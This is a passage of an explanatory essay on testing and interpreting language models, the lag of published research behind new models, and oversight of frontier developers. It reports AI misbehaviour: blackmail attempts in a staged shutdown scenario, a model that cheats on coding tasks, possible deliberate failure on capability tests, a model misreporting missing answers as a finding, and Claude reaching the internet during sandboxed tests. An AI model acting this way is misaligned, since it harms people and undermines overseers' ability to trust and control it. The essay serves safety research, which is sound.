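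One of the failures was a mistake about elicitation. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

Neither the counterexample nor the cluttered chart reveals a mechanism. The counterexample is correct whether Fable reached it by analogy with known results, by discarding thousands of candidates, or in some way nobody has thought of. The ease of checking answers during training may not fully explain the uneven abilities. A program can check a mathematical answer more easily than it can judge a chart, but programs can also check code, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record score of 170 for mathematics and only 164 for software engineering, where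 Fable 5.1 has 167. Differences in training data or methods might explain this, but we cannot tell which from the scores.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is a good guide to everyday behaviour only if a model behaves the same way in both settings. Researchers measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in three main ways.

Researchers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, but this misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. They can also ask the model directly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that can tell the difference when asked may still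 not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks, so researchers also look for signs of recognition in its activations.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment of this third kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario, the model is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. Early in the prompt, the lens gave "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for these and related words, such as "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

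| | Said that it was a test | Attempted blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The fall from 71 to 3 per cent is less informative than it looks, because removing the direction for "fake" might stop the model from mentioning a test even if it still recognised one. The blackmail is better evidence, because the researchers had not removed any direction related to blackmail. Still, words such as "experiment" and "testing" also have ordinary uses, so removing their directions may have affected more than the model's suspicion. In most of the altered runs the model still refused to commit blackmail, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

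The experiment also shows that a clean result can be weaker evidence than it looks. If 180 independent runs contain no blackmail, the true rate is probably below 1.7 per cent, since a higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95 per cent of the time. But in 71 per cent of the runs, the model said it was being tested. That leaves only about 52 runs as evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't say so, and no blackmail in 52 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 5.6 per cent. Even that limit is too low if the model sometimes recognised the test without saying so.

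Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may commit blackmail because blackmail seems to fit the story. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could fail it on purpose. Success on such a test is still good evidence of the skill, because recognising a test does not give a model abilities it lacks.

Even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, a test can mislead by covering the wrong situations. After safety training, the model that Anthropic had allowed to learn to cheat on coding tasks behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but remained misaligned when it worked as a coding agent. On ordinary coding requests, the Jacobian lens gave words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's replies. It gave no such words on other requests, so looking inside the model would not have helped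 a tester who used only those other requests.

### Three kinds of claim

A single genuine success refutes a claim of inability such as "No language model can add two numbers". Some claims of inability rest on proof instead of tests. Barez and colleagues mention that in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular neural networks could and could not represent. A proof about one kind of network still holds when a different kind succeeds.

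The claim that language models add by recalling sums from their training data is a claim about mechanism. Correct answers to new sums can count against it, but finding out what a model does instead requires evidence from inside the model, such as the two paths for addition that researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

"Language models do not understand addition" is a claim about kind, and it depends partly on what "understand" means. In public arguments about AI, people often use evidence for one of these claims as if it settled another.

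### Stochastic parrots

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other islander, attacked by a bear, asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, so it cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller argued that meaning connects words to things outside language, and that a system trained only on words therefore cannot learn it.

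The following year Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the idea its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as stitching together word sequences from its training data according to how those sequences tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper was about the costs and harms of large models, including biased training data.

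Claims that language models cannot do certain tasks have held up poorly. In 2020, Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

There is also evidence against the claim that models work by stitching together remembered phrases. When researchers replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones in Haiku, it named California's capital instead of Texas's, which that claim does not easily explain. Keller and Eisenmann argue more generally that people who infer memorisation from the simple training objective misunderstand optimisation, because rewarding a correct prediction does not determine how a model arrives at it. Still, models do memorise some text, and estimates of how much a training passage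 influences an output can fall almost to zero when a phrase is reordered, which suggests that wording can matter a great deal.

The argument about meaning concerned systems trained only on words, so it no longer applies directly to the many current models that also learn from images or from the results of running code. But someone who thinks meaning requires an intention to communicate could accept every theorem that AI models have proved and still deny that the models understood any of them.

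### A board inside the model

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on sequences could represent what produced them. They trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip the discs they trap. They gave the model only lists of moves such as "C5", without telling it the rules or that there was a board.

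A model trained on games of Othello learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. On games that did begin with that move, this version's error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

Nonlinear probes on the activations identified the state of each square with 1.7 per cent error, compared with about 26 per cent for probes on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for some boards that no real game could produce. Neel Nanda later showed that linear probes work too, if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white".

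These results refute the claim that next-token training can never produce an internal model of a situation. Researchers still dispute how general such a model is. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, found evidence that the network works out the board from many narrow rules, each for a particular pattern of moves and squares. A representation can therefore be accurate even if no single general procedure produces it.

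*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, describes a more serious weakness. The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible streets. Testing the models with every street open had not exposed this flaw, but when the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the share of valid routes fell to 67 per cent in one case.

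We can't infer much from either experiment about what a frontier model represents, because both used small networks trained on one kind of sequence. "World model" also needs a definition, because some people mean any internal state that tracks a situation, and others mean a coherent simulation that still works after the situation changes. The Othello network has a world model in the first sense, while the taxi network does not have one in the second.

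### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

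"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared models that write out their reasoning with ordinary models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. On easy puzzles, the reasoning models did no better. They did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had tokens to spare. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. The researchers took these results as evidence of fundamental limits to the models' reasoning.

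Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that listed the model Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen later said that it began as a joke and contained mistakes, but it correctly pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, have no solution. The Apple team had counted these as failures by the models. Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of room to list so many moves, and showed that the models could write a short program to solve a 15-disk tower.

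The argument about room explains only part of the result, because some models failed on towers whose solutions fitted easily within the limit. Small errors explain more. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the solution, its chance of success is p raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 99.9% | Success if p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
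| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | 4% |

The score can therefore collapse even if the model's ability to choose a move does not, much as all-or-nothing marking made steady progress in arithmetic look sudden. But this calculation does not explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which deserves more attention than the collapse in the score.

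Later tests pointed to faults in both the models and the original puzzles. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that models still had trouble with towers of about eight disks, even when they could solve them in stages. But on river crossings that do have solutions, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then solved a 20-disk tower, which took over a million moves, without a mistake. They had each model call work out a single move and used voting to remove errors. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the result shows that a system built around a model can carry out a plan reliably, but not that the model could plan the solution unaided.

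The Apple team's measurements may well be accurate for the models and prompts it used, but they cannot show that the models' thinking is an illusion, as the paper's title claims. That is a claim about what kind of process the models use, and the experiments measured how often they completed a puzzle. If reasoning means carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, a pocket calculator reasons better than most people, who would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. Haiku reasoned when it used Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, if reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that affect it.

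## How far published research lags behind the models

People who want to know what AI can do in medicine, law or teaching often rely on published studies. By the time a study appears, the developers of the models it tested have usually released newer ones. Several researchers have measured this lag.

### Distance in capability

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the largest of these audits. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly papers, for work on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read each title and abstract, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task. They coded a sample by hand to check the model's output.

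To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Few benchmarks suit every model, because those that challenge new models are too hard for old ones. Epoch therefore uses item-response theory, a method that lets examiners compare candidates who took different exams. In a common form of it, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(s(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))

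where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates capability and difficulty together from a large table of results. Adding the same number to every C and D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models mean anything.

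For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the index score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models researchers used improved roughly two-thirds as fast.

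### Why the gap is smaller in papers that give a date

Among the 746 papers that state when the test took place and have a usable index score, the median gap is only 3.52 points. For nearly all the others, Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume a date. They chose 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later, and then tried other delays:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap |
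|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

A longer delay gives a smaller gap because the paper's model is compared with an earlier, weaker frontier. The 3.52 figure is close to the bottom row, as we would expect if researchers typically finish testing about a year before publication.

But papers that give a date also differ from the rest in other ways. In medicine, 28 per cent of full texts gave a date, compared with 5 per cent in coding. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain full texts for only a quarter of the papers, and those papers came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024. The median gap for papers published in 2024 was only 2.21 points, so the mix of years may explain part of the difference.

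The top row of the table compares nearly every paper's model with the best one available on the day of publication, so it hardly depends on guesses about test dates. The median paper used a model about 15 points behind the best.

Vague model names add more uncertainty. In 1,897 papers, the best model was identified only as "ChatGPT", and the audit counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The full text of 189 of these papers named a specific OpenAI model, which showed that the assumption had overstated the gap in 119 of them and understated it in none. Counting every unspecified "ChatGPT" as the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers the median gap for the whole audit to 2.21 points. The gap stayed positive and kept growing under all these assumptions, so its existence and growth are much better established than its size.

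### Age at publication

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured the lag in days, which doesn't require an index. The study collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models, and recorded the age of the newest model in each. The median age at publication was 474 days. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure was low partly because the models people were testing had only just come out.

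Although the median age levelled off, the share of publications that came out after their model's successor kept rising. Among publications whose model had an identifiable successor, usually from the same developer, Gabashvili found that this share was 68.9 per cent in 2023 and 97 per cent in 2026.

The same delay matters more when models have shorter useful lives. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked how researchers used 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its use in research stays above half its peak, and found that lifespans were 23 per cent shorter with each later release year. If models released in one year last 3 years, those released in the next two years would last about 2.3 and 1.8 years. A one-year delay would then take up 33, 43 and 56 per cent of their lifespans, respectively.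 But the analysis leaves out models whose use was still rising, which may exaggerate how fast lifespans are shrinking.

The lag has been studied most in medicine. Gabashvili reports that Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) examined 5,343 medical publications and found a median model age of 14.2 months. Newer releases were already available for 94 per cent of the papers. Gabashvili's own health-related publications had the same median.

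Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, for *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. The average lag grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the spring of 2026, even though researchers switched to newer models. By the paper's calculation, the lag would have reached about 33 months if they had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023.

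A smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. In 35 of the studies, at least one of the model families tested already had a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these proportions don't describe the whole field, but the published notes on each study help show what causes the delay.

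### Where the lag comes from

One of Iacono's cases is a study of how GPT-4o describes the nature of science. The researchers queried the model on 25 October 2024, 165 days after its release, and the journal published the article 474 days later, so most of the lag came after the test. But the newest models in three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 were already 455 to 722 days old, and peer review cannot explain that lag.

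Gabashvili could separate the time before and after submission for 545 journal articles. The median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. Of 494 articles that had been overtaken by the time they appeared, 398 had already been overtaken at submission. Publishing every manuscript on the day it arrived would have prevented this for only the other 96. But besides research and writing, the time before submission can include months of review at other journals that rejected the paper.

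Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials, the most rigorous kind of medical study, tested models about 14 months older than those in most other studies, and that 62 per cent of trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than the rest. The researchers conclude that the lag comes from which models are chosen, not from how long trials take, but this doesn't follow. A trial may start with a current model and take so long that the developer drops the family before the results appear. Leaving out discontinued families would therefore remove many of the slowest trials from the comparison, and it left only 22 trials.

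Researchers also test cheaper models when stronger ones are available. Companies often release several versions at about the same time, such as GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers whose best model had a stronger sibling that was released within 90 days of it and was available at the time of the test. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points on a capability index, but 2,588 of these papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are exactly 90 days apart in the study's data. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, which excludes those papers and lowers the median to 8.54. On a different capability index, the median difference was zero. Testing cheaper models clearly adds to the lag in some papers, but these figures don't show how much it matters in general.

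Finally, a current model can do badly if researchers turn off its reasoning or give it no tools, which is the problem of elicitation. Only 21.2 per cent of full texts on reasoning models report whether reasoning was on. Just 5.6 per cent of those on models that can use tools report whether the model had any, and about 1 per cent report every setting that applied. If nine settings each lowered a model's performance by 10 per cent, together they would leave it with 39 per cent (0.9⁹). This assumes that the losses are independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge is a simplification. Researchers may also have used the best settings without reporting them.

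### How a sentence about "AI" goes out of date

A study of an old model need not mislead anyone if its conclusion names the model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts instead draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general. This estimate corrects for DeepSeek missing about a quarter of such abstracts in the hand-coded sample. Using only one coder's judgements would make it 50.2 or 58.6 per cent, depending on the coder. The odds that an abstract generalises in this way rose by about 23 per cent with each year of publication.

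They give the imaginary example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, without tools, and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". Suppose the researchers ran the test in October 2024, and submission and publication took as long as Gabashvili's medians:

| Date | Event | Newer or stronger OpenAI models by then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The researchers test GPT-4o mini, released on 18 July | GPT-4o and o1-preview |
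| 13 May 2025 | The journal receives the manuscript | GPT-4.1, released a month earlier |
| 27 September 2025 | The article appears | GPT-5, released seven weeks earlier |
| December 2026 | A hospital manager reads the abstract | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The researchers could accurately have written that GPT-4o mini, without tools, failed at these diagnoses in October 2024, and that would still be true in December 2026. Their broader sentence went beyond the evidence from the start, because they had not tested GPT-4o or o1-preview. With each release it covers more models that they never tested, and the manager may take it as a description of the products now on sale. Because the sentence is about what models cannot do, a single newer model could refute it.

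Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether studies with negative conclusions used weaker models than studies with positive ones. They found no clear difference, so outdated testing is not limited to researchers sceptical of AI.

### When an old result still holds

Gringras and Salahshoor write that a study's findings aren't necessarily less true because it tested an older model. They did not repeat any of the studies, so they cannot tell which conclusions would change with a newer model. Gabashvili likewise warns that a newer model isn't necessarily better at the task being studied.

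Iacono distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models have changed. In his classification, scores, rankings and claims about what AI cannot do are the most likely to go out of date. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, OpenAI reported 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 74.9 per cent for GPT-5, although the test set-ups differed. The kinds of mistake that models make may persist even when scores improve. Findings about whether students trust a chatbot, or how it changes a clinic's work, may last longer still. Iacono has not tested this classification, and even a finding about trust could change if a new model makes far fewer mistakes.

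### Which remedies fit the causes

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject papers that omit any of three core items: the exact model version, whether the claim is about the best AI available or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. This would help readers work out what a study tested, but it would not make the tested model any newer. The test date is not a core item, although missing dates are a major reason estimates of the gap range from under 4 points to nearly 15. A companion document requires the date, but Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two versions.

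Experience with earlier checklists suggests that journals would also have to enforce the rules. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials, already requires trials to state the version of the algorithm. But Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail for only half of the randomised trials that named a model, compared with 83 per cent of studies that tested models against each other. They identified models from titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version only in the full text. In 2025, Ko and colleagues checked 159 medical studies in leading journals. Nearly all gave the model version, but only about half gave the exact prompt or the date of the queries.

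More careful wording would directly address overgeneralisation with almost no extra work. Iacono recommends sentences that name the model, the date and the configuration. He also suggests that authors add a short note when a journal accepts their paper, listing newer models and the conclusions they might affect. The note would be useful even if nobody had time to test those models.

Posting a preprint lets researchers share finished results without waiting for journals, including any that reject the paper, but it doesn't help if they started with an old model. Gabashvili found that models in preprints were about 109 days newer at posting than models in journal manuscripts were at submission, after adjusting for the year and how the studies were found. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for more factors. Researchers who post preprints may also choose newer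 models to study.

Gabashvili and Iacono both suggest publishing results in dated versions that preserve the original analysis and add later updates. Neither has tested whether this works, and a new version updates the evidence only if someone reruns the test. Only 3 of Iacono's 40 studies clearly included a rerun. One of them tested whether ChatGPT follows treatment guidelines for prolonged epileptic seizures. The researchers began with GPT-3.5 in 2023, added GPT-4o and GPT-5 in August 2025, and published three weeks after GPT-5 came out. They did not repeat the test equally often for every model, but their article shows that peer-reviewed work can be current.

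Rerunning a whole study after every release would cost too much, so Iacono proposes repeating a small set of cases chosen in advance, such as those most likely to change the conclusion. With 25 cases and a score of 60 per cent, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. A rerun of that size could detect a jump from 33 to 75 per cent but would miss most smaller changes. It also could not give a new overall score, because the cases are deliberately unrepresentative. Iacono says researchers still need to find out whether small reruns predict the results of full ones.

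Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers either specify the newest model when they register a trial or design the trial so that they can replace the model. Replacing it would keep the trial more current, but if the model changed halfway through, the overall result would be an average over two different treatments. Gringras and Salahshoor also want funders to consider paying for access to stronger models. That would help if cost keeps researchers on cheaper models, but none of these audits measured why researchers chose their models.

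## Why explanations fall behind new models

Explaining a model takes months, and developers release newer ones in the meantime. This happens even at Anthropic, whose researchers have full access to Claude models and can start work before a release.

| Model studied | Release | Main study of its internals | Delay | Strongest Claude model announced by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Attribution graphs, March 2025 | 5 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
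| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Natural language autoencoders, May 2026 | 3 months | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Jacobian lens, July 2026 | Over 9 months | Claude Mythos 5 |

These delays are short compared with the median delay of 474 days for publications that evaluate models from the outside. They also include the time spent developing a method, because each study introduced a new one. By May 2026, Anthropic had used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

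Detailed explanations lag further behind. The Haiku study traced computations step by step, while the two later studies mostly read what an activation contains. More than two years after its release, Haiku is still the Claude model whose circuits researchers have described in the most detail.

### Every model needs its own tools

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary lists directions in the activation space of one model. Training starts from random weights, so a second model will generally store the same concept along a different direction. In the simplest case, the second model's activations are a rotated copy of the first's:

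h′ = Qh

where Q is a rotation matrix. If w·h measured deception in the old model, (Qw)·h′ would measure it in the new one, because rotating both vectors leaves their dot product unchanged. But nobody knows Q, and without it the old w is little better than a random direction. Real models differ by more than a rotation, and often in their number of dimensions too, so researchers have to train dictionaries, transcoders and verbalisers again.

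Few groups publish how much computing this takes. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the share of variance explained by their autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B from 0.38 to 0.71, which took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 processor-hours. That share grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the training needed.

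These amounts are small for a developer. Training Gemma 3 27B on its 14 trillion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token), or about 1.6 million hours on one H100 GPU at 40 per cent efficiency. A university would find the tools harder to afford. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that their method, which trains two full language models, may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale.

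The computing required cannot explain the whole delay, though. The Sonnet 4.5 study used the Jacobian lens, which does not require training a second network, yet it took the longest of the three to appear. Much of that time presumably went into inventing the method, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

Researchers can sometimes reuse a tool on different versions of one model. Anthropic typically trained its natural language autoencoders from early post-training snapshots, and they also seemed to work on the pretrained model and other versions, although the team did not study this carefully. The tool's findings may still differ between versions. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message, but only after post-training,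 so an explanation of the pretrained model would have missed them.

### Changes in design

Architectures change more slowly than weights, but a new architecture can break an interpretability method. In many recent models, each MLP layer consists of separate small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, uses 8 of 256 experts for each token in most layers, plus one that every token passes through. Two nearly identical vectors can go to different experts, so a transcoder has to imitate both the experts and the abrupt switches between them. A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers repeatedly, and each layer does different work on each pass, so researchers would probably need a separate lens for every pass.

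Barez and colleagues list applying methods to models other than transformers as one of the field's open problems. This problem has probably delayed research less than the other causes so far, because most frontier models still have the residual stream and attention heads that the tools rely on.

### Longer runs

An attribution graph explains one token, but people now use models as agents that work for hours. A verbaliser that writes about 500 tokens per activation would produce 5 million tokens to describe a single layer of a 10,000-token transcript, and a person would need about 250 hours to read them.

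Researchers can describe a sample of positions instead, but they may miss what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 tokens from each response to find out how often a model recognised a test without saying so. In the blackmail scenario, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own text did. The response ran to thousands of tokens and mentioned the test only in a short passage, and even tokens right beside that passage had descriptions with no sign of awareness. If 20 of 5,000 positions contain the evidence, a random sample of 50 has only an 18 per cent chance of including any of them.

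Even searching the plain text is difficult at this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. While collecting material for an outside evaluator, Anthropic noticed that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute each, a person working without breaks would need more than 17 years to review them. The wider search found no further case of similar severity, but it looked for what the models had done, and explaining why they did it takes more work on each case.

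### What outsiders cannot see

Most frontier companies keep their weights private, so only their own staff can use any of these tools on them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index also added companies and revised its questions, which may explain part of the fall. Companies were especially secretive about training data, which can help explain a model's behavior. Opus 4.6's training data, for example, confirmed why early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian.

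Outsiders cannot study unreleased models. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had built two successors to Mythos 5 and that its staff were heavily using the stronger one, called Model 2. Even with perfect tools and the weights of every released model, an outside researcher could not have studied either successor.

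### Faster progress and missing evidence

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

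The main public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores after October 2025 rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or to 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

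An explained model trails the newest one by roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the delay in explaining it. Gringras and Salahshoor measured frontier progress at 12.5 index points a year, so a nine-month delay leaves a gap of about 9 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would leave a gap of about 19 points, and researchers would have to finish in half the time to stay equally close. The gap is only a rough guide to how much remains unexplained, because a model with a higher score does not necessarily contain proportionally more new mechanisms.

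Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

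They also cannot easily check it against public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looks only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

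METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the share going to safety research, including interpretability, is growing or shrinking.

### A low risk that rests on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The argument began with the claim that the models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, then addressed known and unknown forms of misalignment and the safeguards that would limit the damage.

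*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

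If researchers could show that a model had no harmful aims, that might give some reassurance about a more capable model built in the same way. The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with every improvement, and METR's own measurements suggest the improvements are coming faster. The following month, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

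### Knowledge that carries over

Researchers can use mechanisms found in earlier models to decide where to look in a new one and which experiments to run. For example, induction heads have turned up in many transformers, and Opus 4.6 seems to plan its rhymes as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Researchers still have to run the experiments on the new model, because the results can differ. One of the edits that changed Haiku's rhyme had no effect on Opus 4.6.

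General laws, such as scaling laws, have the advantage that researchers can work them out before a new model is finished. No study of features or circuits has produced anything similar for a frontier model. But the laws that work best predict only average loss.

Open-weight models let researchers share the work of building tools. Once one group trains a dictionary for such a model, anyone can use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished autoencoders for several open models, and the website Neuronpedia lets people try them and the Jacobian lens without training anything. Outsiders can also repeat experiments. Nanda's team did so and found that some of the Claude results held in Qwen and others did not.

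This is probably the most dependable of the three, because it lets people with no stake in a result show that it is wrong. It helps less with the newest systems. Finding a mechanism in an open model gives researchers a reason to look for it in a closed one, but only the company that owns the closed model can look.

### AI systems that study AI systems

Automated interpretability, in which AI systems do the research, is the development most likely to change the pace. It began with labelling in 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, more than any team of people would have attempted. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Only about one in 300 descriptions, just over 1,000 in total, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

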